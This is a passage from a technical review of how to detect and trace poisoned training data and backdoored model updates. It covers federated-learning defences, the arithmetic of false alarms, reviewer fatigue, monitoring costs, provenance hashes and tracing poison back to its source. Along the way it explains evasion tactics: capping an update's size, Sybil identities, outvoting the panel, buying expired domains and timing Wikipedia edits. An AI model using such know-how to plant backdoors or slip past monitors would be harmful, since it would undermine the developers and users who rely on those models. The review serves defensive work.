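An update that points roughly opposite to g_0 has a negative cosine, so its trust score is zero. The server rescales every update to the length of g_0, so nobody gains influence by sending a large one, and then averages the updates, weighted by their trust scores. If three participants have cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, their weights are 75%, 25% and zero.

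Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, mostly with 100 participants, of whom 20% were malicious. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor worked on 2% of triggered photographs, compared with 100% under plain averaging. An attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate only from 18% to 20%. The paper reports no detection or false positive rates, because the method adjusts participants' influence without classifying anyone as malicious.

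These results depend on trusted examples that resemble the participants' data. When 60% of the trusted photographs came from one of the ten classes, the specially designed attack raised the error rate to 68%. An operator can avoid such an obvious imbalance, but may not know what else the trusted examples are missing, since the participants' data is private.

### Asking participants to vote

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, check the shared model after the server has combined the updates. Ten randomly chosen participants receive the new model and a series of recent accepted ones, and test them all on their own data. For each class of image, they calculate how the error rate changed from one version to the next. A participant votes to reject the new model if its latest changes are outliers compared with the earlier ones. The server discards the model and returns to the previous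 one if

number of votes to reject ≥ q

In one experiment, 100 participants trained a model on CIFAR-10, and an attacker tried to make it classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With q = 5 and a history of 20 changes, the voters caught every attack and rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean rounds. When the server checked alone, using its own data, it rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds. On handwritten characters from 3,550 people, the voters caught every attack and rejected no clean rounds.

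However, each setting included at most 15 attacks, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 80%. Detection also depended heavily on the length of the history. With a history of 10 changes, the voters missed every attack on the handwritten characters, and with 30 they missed 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 in one setting.

Participants have to download the earlier models, which totaled about 200 MB before compression in this experiment. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the same number of earlier models would take up nearly 300 GB.

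### Later tests and replacements

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested FLDetector and FLTrust and proposed a replacement, SafeFL. SafeFL's server creates 100 artificial examples instead of collecting trusted data. It adjusts them until training on them moves a model along roughly the same path the shared model took in its first 25 to 30 rounds. It then measures how badly each participant's model does on these examples, groups models with similar results and accepts the largest group.

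The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 100 participants. In every row except the first, 30 of them were malicious. In the distributed backdoor attack, each malicious participant plants only part of the trigger.

| Attack | FLDetector: detection / false positive rate | FLTrust: detection / false positive rate | SafeFL: detection / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 35% | – / 18% | – / 0% |
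| Updates designed to lower accuracy | 98% / 5% | 84% / 15% | 100% / 0% |
| Enlarged backdoor updates | 100% / 0% | 59% / 18% | 100% / 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 85% / 9% | 79% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| Lower accuracy and distributed backdoor together | 67% / 4% | 85% / 11% | 100% / 6% |

The paper's labels for missed attackers and wrongly flagged participants are swapped in these rates because, with 30% of participants malicious, its error rates match its accuracy figures only after the swap.

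FLDetector did worst when there was no attack, wrongly flagging 32% to 48% of participants across five datasets. It may have treated ordinary differences between honest participants as a split between honest and malicious ones. FLTrust wrongly flagged 11% to 25%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLTrust, because an attacker with a very small positive trust score counts as missed even though it has little influence on the model.

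SafeFL's near-perfect results need independent confirmation. Dou and colleagues tested a version that flags the half of participants with the worst results in every round. With no attack, every participant is honest, so this version should classify only about half of them correctly, but the paper reports 92% to 99%. The version in the table uses a different rule, but the discrepancy raises doubts about how the researchers calculated the rates.

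Other studies suggest the early results were too optimistic. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers when participants had different kinds of data. According to *SoK* (2025), which introduces a common benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences, researchers have usually tested defences against poisoned data and against manipulated updates separately. Operators don't know in advance which kind of attack they will face.

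### Honest participants with unusual data

A children's hospital that trains a model with general hospitals will send different updates because its patients differ from theirs. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that unusual updates can also come from software bugs and communication errors. If a monitor compares participants only with one another, it may therefore reject the updates that would teach the model most about a small group.

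When honest participants' updates differ widely, a poisoned update can lie well within the normal range. *GShield* (2025) tries to solve this by grouping updates that point in similar directions, learning the normal range of similarity within the benign group, and accepting only updates that fall in that range. This should work better than a single fixed threshold, although a small group of honest participants could still look like outliers.

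Khan and colleagues found that about half of the 50 studies they reviewed distributed the data evenly among participants, which makes attackers easier to spot. About 30% used only MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits on which even weak defences can look good. Only 4% measured how well the final model worked for individual participants. The rest could have missed that a defence was keeping overall accuracy high by ignoring participants with unusual data.

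### When the server can't see individual updates

An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it, so many systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two participants agree on a secret random number, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 40, the server receives 43 and −35. It can't work out either original update from these numbers, but they still add up to 8.

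FLDetector, FLTrust and SafeFL need the individual updates, so they can't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Voting is compatible with it because the voters examine only the combined model. But a vote doesn't identify the attacker, so the server has to discard all the updates from that round, and the attacker can try again in a later one.

One compromise is to reveal only the sum of the updates from each small group. *DSFL* (2025) proposes a version with two servers, and such schemes generally protect privacy only if the servers don't share information with each other. Group sums make detection harder. In a sum of ten updates, one participant's deviation stays the same size while the random variation among honest updates grows by a factor of √10, so the deviation is only about a third as large relative to that variation.

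The server can narrow down the source of an abnormal update by checking sums over overlapping groups of participants. If nine participants form a three-by-three grid, the server can check the sum of the updates in each row and column. If the second row and third column both look abnormal, the participant where they cross is the likely cause. Two attackers in different rows and columns would put four participants under suspicion. FedGT uses this general approach, known as group testing, but each additional sum gives the server more information about individual participants.

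Other methods compare updates without revealing them. PEAR, for example, compares encrypted updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines existing robust averaging rules with a method for computing on disguised data. The combination can protect privacy, but it has the same weaknesses as the rules it uses, some of which do worse when participants' data differs.

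Monitoring can also require less information from participants. The method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) collects only each participant's training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits that participant's data, and checks for sudden departures from the usual trend. In the experiment, the malicious participant's reported losses jumped erratically and were easy to spot. Since participants report their own losses, an attacker could presumably avoid detection by reporting plausible ones.

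Secure aggregation does not protect participants from a dishonest server, which can put a backdoor in the shared model before sending it out. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a check for this attack in which participants compare the size of the latest change to the model with 20 earlier ones. The poisoned change was two to three times larger than normal, so it was easy to detect, but the paper warns that an attacker who deliberately limits the size of the change could get past the check.

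### What a participant's history adds

A check of a single round can't distinguish one odd update from a long series of them. A monitor that keeps each participant's history can add up weak evidence over many rounds, as CUSUM does for a data stream. But honest participants with unusual data also deviate consistently from the others, so a long history helps most when the monitor compares participants with their own past.

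A history also lets the server respond gradually. The loss-based method reduces a participant's weight for several rounds after they trigger an alarm, so an attacker can't regain full influence by behaving well in the next round. Permanent exclusion would be risky with a weak detector. If each honest participant had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in every round, more than 99% would be excluded after 100 rounds. SafeFL therefore ignores flagged participants only for the current round.

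Many participants never build up a history. FLDetector's original experiments included everyone in every round, which is realistic for a few dozen banks or hospitals but not for millions of phones. Khan and colleagues used a language dataset with 342,477 users, and the server chose 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds. If it chose them at random, only about 2% of users would take part more than once. Their untargeted attack had no effect in this system even with plain averaging, so the lack of history doesn't always make poisoning easy, though a backdoor might still work.

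An attacker can also discard its history by rejoining under a new identity. The operator can give newcomers little weight until they have taken part for a while, but honest newcomers would then contribute less, and in a system with millions of phones almost every participant is a newcomer. *FedRecover* (2022) points out that detecting malicious participants is related to detecting Sybils, fake identities that one person controls, and that existing methods for the latter could help. Limiting each source's share of the data would also help if the operator could tell which identities belong to the same source.

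Colluding identities can divide an attack so that each one looks less suspicious, as in the distributed backdoor. FoolsGold, an earlier defence, checks for participants whose updates are unusually similar. This can expose a group of fake identities working towards the same goal, but an attacker with a single identity can evade it.

Fake identities can also corrupt the vote. Andreina and colleagues estimate that a panel of ten can tolerate three malicious voters if half of the honest ones may misjudge the model. If 5% of a large pool of participants are malicious, a random panel will include four or more of them about once in 1,000 rounds. If 20% are malicious, this will happen about once in eight rounds, giving the attacker many chances over hundreds of rounds to outvote the honest participants.

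## What false alarms and running costs imply

A monitor that checks every document and every update will also flag clean ones, and someone has to deal with each alarm. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real from the base rate p, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Among N items, pN are poisoned, and the monitor flags d·pN of them. It also flags f·(1 − p)N clean ones. So

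share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the developer of the weekly assistant uses a screening test that flags 95% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones. In a week when 250 of the 10 million documents are poisoned, the test flags about 237 of them and about 100,000 clean ones, so only one flag in 422 is correct. In weeks without poison every flag is false, so if an attack comes once a year, only about one in 22,000 of the year's flags is correct.

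Catching all 250 poisoned documents would raise the share of flags that are real only from 0.24% to 0.25%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to equal p·d/(1 − p), which is about 0.0024%, or one false alarm per 42,000 clean documents. To confirm with 95% confidence that a test's false-alarm rate is this low, the developer would have to run it on about 126,000 trusted documents without a single false alarm.

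Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In the example, a small network writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is one in 50,000, close to the weekly assistant's one in 40,000. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate and still catch most intrusions. Axelsson wrote that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off" by the time there are 100 false alarms a day, when about 2% of alarms would be real.

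The same arithmetic explains why detectors look much better in experiments than they would in use. Zhao and colleagues' gradient test wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the clean examples in one dataset, but more than half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, because 10% of the dataset was. In the weekly example, only one flag in 3,600 would be correct at that false-alarm rate, even if the test caught all the poison.

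### False alarms on model updates

A developer has far fewer updates than documents to check, so a much higher false positive rate may be tolerable. Bulut's language-model reviewer, which read a one-page summary of each weight change, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. If false alarms on different updates are independent, the chance of at least one in n clean updates is

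1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At the measured false positive rate (f) of 2.2%, a developer who updates every week has about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and would get 1.1 on average. The true rate could be as high as 4.1%, which would raise these figures to about 88% and 2.1. A developer who updates every five hours would get about 38 false alarms a year at the measured rate, or one every nine or ten days.

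If one update in 1,000 is poisoned, fewer than 4% of the alarms are real. But 1,000 weekly updates take 19 years, and the reviewer would raise about 22 false alarms in that time. Most teams could thoroughly investigate one alarm a year. A low share of real alarms makes each alarm less credible, but the workload depends on the number of alarms, which can be small even when most are false. An update that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being poisoned, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check.

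The independence assumption is doubtful for updates from a single supplier, because they often share a training recipe and much of their data. If one update triggers a false alarm, the next may do so for the same reason. The average number of false alarms a year stays the same, but they cluster, so more years pass without any. Reviewing a flagged update again doesn't help much. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, the verdict was the same every time. Of the seven clean updates that the reviewer flagged, it flagged five again under a brief that allowed a redirect.

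Repeated testing also limits how many checks a developer can add. If five independent checks each have a false positive rate of 2.2% and any one of them can stop a release, about 10% of clean updates will be held up. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% a year with weekly updates, the checks would need a combined false positive rate of about 0.1% per update.

### Discarding documents or reviewing them

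Software can discard flagged documents automatically, but this shrinks the training set. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such filtering, though they were removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon, not poisoned data. Their simplest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the rest averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Some of their other filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one, so differences this small may be due to chance.

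Losing 1% of a huge web crawl would therefore probably make little difference on average. However, the discarded documents may have a lot in common, because a test that measures distance from the baseline is most likely to discard new topics, rare languages and specialised writing. Suppose 50,000 of the weekly documents are in a minority language and the test flags half of them. The assistant would lose half its new text in that language, although the overall loss could still be 1%. A developer should track how much the filter discards from each language, subject and source.

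Human review avoids most of this loss but takes a lot of labour. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis, assumes for illustration that an annotator takes 2.5 minutes to read an article and costs €25 an hour. At those rates, reading 100,000 flagged documents a week would take about 4,200 hours and cost €104,000. This would occupy more than 100 people full-time, and they would spend nearly all of that time on clean documents. If the false positive rate were low enough that half of the flags were real, one person could do the review in about 20 hours a week.

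Discarding flagged items is the obvious choice for web text, because it is plentiful and cheap. Review makes more sense for fine-tuning examples, because a developer has fewer of them and may have paid a contractor for each one. Review is also the only sensible choice for model updates, because a developer can't routinely throw away the work that went into them.

### What too many alarms do to reviewers

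The reading costs are based on reviewers working as well on the last document as on the first, but computer security teams have long worried that people don't. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even on the quietest days, nine people working eight hours would have had about 11 seconds per alert, although software handled some of the alerts from 2020.

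About 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, events that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. Most of the alerts were therefore not mistakes in the usual sense. Still, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the alerts.

Monitors for poisoning would also have many benign triggers, such as a supplier's switch from miles to kilometres, and a better statistical test would only detect these sooner. Benign triggers may explain why, in one of the interview studies that Yang and colleagues review, 18 security staff complained about the number of alerts but were not concerned about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) then interviewed 20 more for *99% False Positives*, who generally thought that most so-called false positives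 were benign triggers.

Medical researchers have measured how people respond to many alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that software showed to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

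These are correlations between clinicians, and accepting a reminder isn't always the right decision. An earlier review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Still, the results suggest that a developer should remove repeated alarms before worrying about how long a reviewer has been on the job. One hospital described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. When the hospital tightened its criteria, alerts fell by 75% and acceptance improved.

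People also miss things more often when they are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching pictures for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, and that it is hard to counter.

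Reading text for poison is a different task, so the 30% may not carry over. If it did carry over, reviewers of the weekly assistant's data would recognise only about 166 of the 237 poisoned documents they see, and the overall detection rate would fall from 95% to 66%. Poison would be even rarer in that queue than the targets were in the experiment. A developer can measure the problem by adding known examples of poison to the queue and counting how many the reviewers miss, as long as somebody removes the examples before training.

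### What the checks cost to run

Some types of check cost far more to run than others. *IdeaLens* (2026) compares the costs of two ways to detect AI-written material in documents averaging about 1,000 words. A small detector that uses only the wording costs about $0.0005 per document, while having a language model extract and assess the ideas costs $0.018 to $0.06. For 10 million documents a week, the small detector would cost about $5,000 and the language model $180,000 to $600,000. Prices for poison screening would be different, but the gap would probably be similar.

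O'Brien and colleagues limited computation by running a simple test on every document and a more computationally intensive one only on those that remained suspicious. A search for listed terms cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents, and a text classifier checked the rest. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Including preparing the term list and classifier, filtering used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that was preparation, which a developer who filters every week would not have to repeat each time.

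Comparing updates can be quick for the reviewer but take a lot of compute to prepare. Bulut's reviews typically took 12 seconds and 8,500 input tokens each, but they also relied on 52 clean fine-tunes of the same base model to show what normal changes look like. Fine-tuning and checking a model this small took about a minute and a half, so all 52 would take a little over an hour. For a large model, they could take about 52 times as much compute as the fine-tune under review, although the developer can reuse them as long as the base model stays the same.

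### A simple cost model

A developer can put these costs together with the harm that poisoning does:

yearly cost = I + F·r + A·(u·T + k)

I is the cost of running the checks, F is the number of false alarms a year, and r is the cost of investigating one. A is the number of attacks a year, u is the harm an attack does per hour before the alarm, T is the detection delay in hours, and k is the cost of cleaning up after an attack. If the monitor or a reviewer misses an attack, T lasts until someone discovers the attack another way, so the model should also include reviewers' mistakes.

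Clean-up can be the largest cost. In Yang and colleagues' study, the security team detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but investigating an attack took 53 days on average. Most developers can estimate I and r fairly well but largely have to guess A and u.

Some questions can still be settled with the model. Suppose an expert takes two days to investigate a flagged update, which costs €1,600 at the rate above. False alarms from weekly reviews would then cost about €1,800 a year. If one update in 1,000 is poisoned and the reviewer catches 85% of those, false alarms cost about €41,000 for every poisoned update caught. A backdoor in a widely used coding assistant could easily do more than €41,000 of harm, so the review would be worth it even though more than 96% of its alarms are false.

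Reading the flagged documents individually looks much worse. At €104,000 a week, and with one attack a year, the developer would spend €5.4 million to find each attack.

### Fewer false alarms and longer delays

An operator can make false alarms rarer by raising a monitor's threshold, but this lengthens the delay T. The table uses the earlier CUSUM formulas to show how much longer the delay gets for 1,000 suppliers, each with its own monitor and 5,000 documents a week. One attacker poisons a supplier's data abruptly, shifting the hourly average by 0.5 standard deviations, while another does it slowly, shifting the average by 0.014. As before, each monitor is tuned to the shift it faces, which favours the defender.

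| Time to false alarm, per monitor | False alarms a year, all monitors | Abrupt: delay | Abrupt: poisoned documents | Slow: delay | Slow: poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 8,760 | 31 hours | about 50 | 760 hours | about 30 |
| 10,000 hours | 876 | 49 hours | about 75 | 4,640 hours | about 200 |
| 100,000 hours | 88 | 67 hours | about 100 | 16,840 hours | about 720 |

Raising the average time between false alarms from 10,000 to 100,000 hours removes nine out of ten false alarms. If each takes an expert two hours to investigate, this saves about €158,000 a year. It delays detection of an abrupt attack by only 18 hours. With one such attack a year, the change saves money overall unless each extra hour of delay causes more than about €8,600 of harm.

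Against the slow attack, the same change adds 12,200 hours of delay, or almost 17 months, and stops being worthwhile once the attack does more than €13 of harm per hour. A slow attacker plants about 35 times fewer documents per hour and presumably does less harm in that time. But the break-even point is more than 600 times lower, so the slower pace doesn't make up for the extra delay.

The contrast is starker if poison does harm only once enough has accumulated. At all three settings, the abrupt attacker stays on average well below the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed, while the slow attacker passes that number at the highest setting. An operator can therefore make alarms about abrupt changes rare, and should spend some of the saved hours investigating slow changes, for which more frequent false alarms are worth tolerating.

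### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Running a cheap test first saves reviewers' time as well as computation. Suppose the cheap test flags 1% of clean documents, and a language model reads only the flagged ones. At the prices above, the language model would cost between $1,800 and $6,000 a week instead of at least $180,000. If it also detects 95% of the poisoned documents it reads and flags 1% of the clean ones, and its errors are independent of the cheap test's, it would flag about 226 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones. About 18% of the documents left for human review would then be poisoned, and a person could read all of them in 51 hours.

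The result depends heavily on that independence. The clean documents that reach the language model already looked suspicious, and the model may flag them for the same reasons. If it flagged half of them, reviewers would still get 50,000 clean documents, and fewer than one in 200 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Later checks can't recover poisoned documents that the low-compute first test misses, so that test should have a very high detection rate, even if it flags many clean documents. O'Brien and colleagues had an advantage here because dangerous biology tends to have its own vocabulary, whereas poisoned text needn't contain any telltale words. If a developer had used the spectral score to select programs for a language model to check, at least 72% of Improta's insecure programs would never have reached the model.

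### Combining checks that fail differently

An operator can also run two checks on everything and raise an alarm only when both flag the same item. If their false alarms are independent, the combined false positive rate is the product of the two rates. Bulut's experiment allows a rough test of how this rule affects detection, because the same language model reviewed updates both from their weights and from a comparison of outputs. Of the 47 backdoored updates, it flagged 39 with both methods, 7 only from the outputs and 1 only from the weights. Requiring both methods to agree would have caught 83%, slightly fewer than the 85% caught from the weights alone. Accepting an alarm from either would have caught all 47.

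Checking the weights falsely flagged 2.2% of clean updates, and checking the outputs falsely flagged 0.6%. If these errors are independent, both methods would flag the same clean update about once in 7,300. With one poisoned update in 1,000, about 86% of the updates flagged by both methods would then be poisoned. If every clean update flagged from its outputs was also flagged from its weights, that share would fall to about 12%. The 0.6% rate rests on a single false alarm among 160 updates, so even the 12% estimate is uncertain.

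Checks that use the same evidence don't fail independently. Bulut's language model wrongly flagged 12 clean updates of three kinds, and the short script that read the same weight pages flagged 8 of those 12. If their errors were independent, the script would be expected to flag fewer than one of them, given its overall false positive rates. Replacing the language model with another one, or combining its output with a script's, would therefore add less protection than the separate error rates suggest. Checks of the data, the weights and the behaviour are more likely to fail for different reasons, although a large legitimate update could set off all three.

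### Looking harder at risky sources

A developer can raise the base rate by concentrating tests on the sources most likely to contain poison. Suppose 5% of the weekly documents come from unfamiliar sources, including 225 of the 250 poisoned ones. Testing only this group would produce about 214 true flags and 5,000 false ones. About 4% of the flags would be correct, up from 0.24%, and the developer would run a twentieth as many tests.

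Testing only unfamiliar sources would miss the 25 poisoned documents in the familiar ones. An attacker who learned the rule could also take over a familiar source, or supply clean data from a new source until it became familiar. The developer therefore has to keep testing a random sample from familiar sources. The sample is unlikely to catch one small attack, but it can show whether familiar sources are much riskier than assumed.

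### Grouping alarms by source

Counting the flags from each source makes much better use of a weak test. With a false positive rate of 1%, a clean supplier delivering 5,000 documents gets about 50 flags, usually between 36 and 64. If 250 of the documents are poisoned, the expected number is 285. A reviewer checking flags one at a time would find almost all of them false, but would notice this supplier immediately from the totals. With 2,000 suppliers of this size, an alarm set at 90 flags would hardly ever go off by chance.

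This calculation again assumes that false flags are independent. A supplier who starts to cover a new subject may have hundreds of clean documents flagged at once, so the operator should compare each supplier with its own history as well as with the others. The alarm then leads to a single investigation, and a sample of the flagged documents may be enough to explain the alarm. Grouping flags by supplier also removes most of the repetition that seemed to put off the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study.

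Grouping flags by supplier works less well when the poisoned documents come from several suppliers. If ten suppliers each delivered 25 of the poisoned documents, each would get about 74 flags, and one or two clean suppliers would probably reach that number in the same week. If the poison came from hundreds of unrelated websites, the operator could instead group flagged documents by content, since an attacker who wants to teach a model one thing usually has to repeat it.

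When an alarm is borderline, the operator can wait for more evidence before deciding whether to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. For training data, the operator could hold back a supplier's documents until more flags arrive or the supplier explains the existing ones.

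### What practitioners say about cost and expertise

Many organisations struggle to pay for monitoring or to find people who can do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It covers all kinds of monitoring after release, and it records what practitioners said without measuring the costs.

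Participants said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive. They were particularly concerned about long tasks carried out by AI agents and the cost of keeping people involved. One of the papers reviewed warns that people may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Participants also found it hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One said that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. A small company might therefore buy a good detector but have nobody who can tell whether its alarms are real.

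Practitioners also lack agreed rules for many of the decisions this arithmetic requires. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and participants wanted clearer baselines and thresholds for taking action. Some didn't know what their organisation would do after detecting an anomaly. The report's open questions include how often to check (one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"), how to balance automated and human review, and whether to monitor according to risk.

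Another gap is the shortage of reliable labelled data. A developer can't estimate its monitor's false positive rate without documents and updates known to be clean, and a rate published for someone else's data may be badly wrong for its own. Investigated alarms can supply some of the missing labels if reviewers record what they found, but they only show how often alarms are wrong. To estimate how much poison the monitor misses, reviewers would also have to examine some documents that it never flagged.

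## Keeping records, tracing the source and rolling back

Some poison will reach a model before monitoring detects it. How much of the damage a developer can then repair depends largely on records made months earlier, before anyone suspected a problem.

The record of where data came from and what happened to it is known as its provenance. For each data addition, a useful entry contains the source, the time of arrival, the processing steps, the screening scores and a cryptographic hash. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns a file x of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint:

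h = H(x)

The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The developer can therefore check whether a stored file has changed by computing its fingerprint again and comparing it with h.

Each model version also needs a manifest, which lists the hashes of everything it trained on, in training order. Without one, a developer who finds a poisoned document can't tell which versions trained on it. For the weekly assistant's 10 million new documents, the hashes take 320 MB a week, or about 17 GB a year. The manifest should also identify the starting model, the training code and the random numbers used, so that the developer can repeat the run.

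An intruder who can alter the data may be able to alter the list of hashes too. The publisher can guard against this by digitally signing the list with a secret key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NSA guidance recommends both provenance tracking and signatures. A signature shows who approved a file, but the file may still be poisoned.

| What happened | Result of the hash check |
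|---|---|
| Someone altered a stored document | Mismatch |
| A web page served a different image after the dataset's maintainer recorded it | Mismatch |
| A website compressed a harmless image again | Mismatch, a false alarm |
| A supplier's data was poisoned before anyone computed its hash | Match |
| An attacker posted a poisoned comment before the crawler arrived | Match |

A hash check can show that a file has changed since someone recorded its hash, but it cannot detect a file that was malicious from the start.

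### Web pages that change after indexing

Many image datasets are too large or legally too risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a user may download something different from what the maintainer saw, because domain names expire and whoever buys an expired one controls what it serves.

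In LAION-400M, an index of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In a much older dataset, from 2010, the figure was 6.48%. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought some of the domains for ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images changed how a model classified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They looked for signs that anyone had done this in practice and found none.

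Snapshots of websites can also preserve malicious edits that are later undone. Volunteers usually revert such edits to Wikipedia quickly, but many training sets use periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. The times of these copies were predictable, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, ignoring bans on vandals and limits on how fast one person can edit. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2%.

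Hashes don't help here because the official copy itself contains the malicious text. Wikipedia could instead hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Of the malicious edits that volunteers undo, about half are undone within five minutes and about 90% within a day. This would not catch an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include image hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. However, three large datasets released later in 2023 had no hashes.

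Checking hashes can also discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of which were presumably harmless images that a website had resized or compressed. More tolerant "perceptual" hashes would keep these, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. The most reliable solution is for developers to keep the copy from the first download, if they have the storage space and the legal right.

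### From the alarm to the repair

After an alarm, the developer has to do several things in roughly this order:

1. Hold the update. The last trusted version stays in service, and training on the suspect source stops.
2. Preserve the evidence. Someone copies the suspect weights, data, logs and conversations to storage that nobody can overwrite.
3. Confirm the problem by reproducing the behaviour and ruling out ordinary causes, such as a software bug or a change of units.
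4. Trace the behaviour to the training data behind it, and that data to its source.
5. Remove the data, along with anything derived from it, such as summaries that a model wrote.
6. Roll back, which means returning to an earlier version believed to be clean, or retrain without the data.
7. Test the result, and test it again after later training, because Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can make an almost inactive backdoor work.

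The first two steps need little effort and can be undone, so a developer can take them on weak evidence. Removing data before copying it may leave nothing to trace. The developer should finish tracing before accusing a supplier, and should be cautious even then.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its training data

Finding the responsible data is hard because poisoned items work as a group. Removing any one changes almost nothing, and there are too many possible groups to test them all. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) solves this for classifiers by repeatedly discarding groups shown not to have contributed to the attack.

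Suppose a model F gives an input x_a the wrong label y_a. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to y_a, so a lower loss means that the attack works better. The investigator takes away a group of training items, D_1, and obtains a new model F⁻. The group counts as innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a) ≤ ℓ(F(x_a), y_a)

The attack works at least as well without the clean data, because removing it leaves a larger share of poison in what remains.

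To form the groups, the method computes a gradient for each training item. The gradient describes how the model's last layer would have to change for the model to give every label the same probability for that item. Items that shaped the model in similar ways have similar gradients, and k-means uses the gradients to split the items into two groups.

Retraining the model to test each group would take too long. Shan and colleagues instead fine-tune it to give equal probability to every label for the items in D_1 while still labelling the rest correctly. If D_1 is judged innocent, they discard it and split the remaining items again. They stop when they find no more innocent groups.

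In one attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, the loss was initially 0.09, or a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. Removing an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), while removing a poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). Because the gap was so wide, the method needed only about three rounds.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the items the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. It took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The items it missed in one attack seem to have mattered little, since removing them lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned items chosen at random. Precision and recall stayed above 90% when the researchers tried to mislead the method in several ways, and stronger attempts tended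 to make the attack itself fail.

The results are impressive, but they come from image and malware classifiers, and 10% of the training data was poisoned in the standard backdoor tests. The method also starts from a known wrong answer, so it can't search for a backdoor that nobody has seen in action.

### Tracing the output of language models

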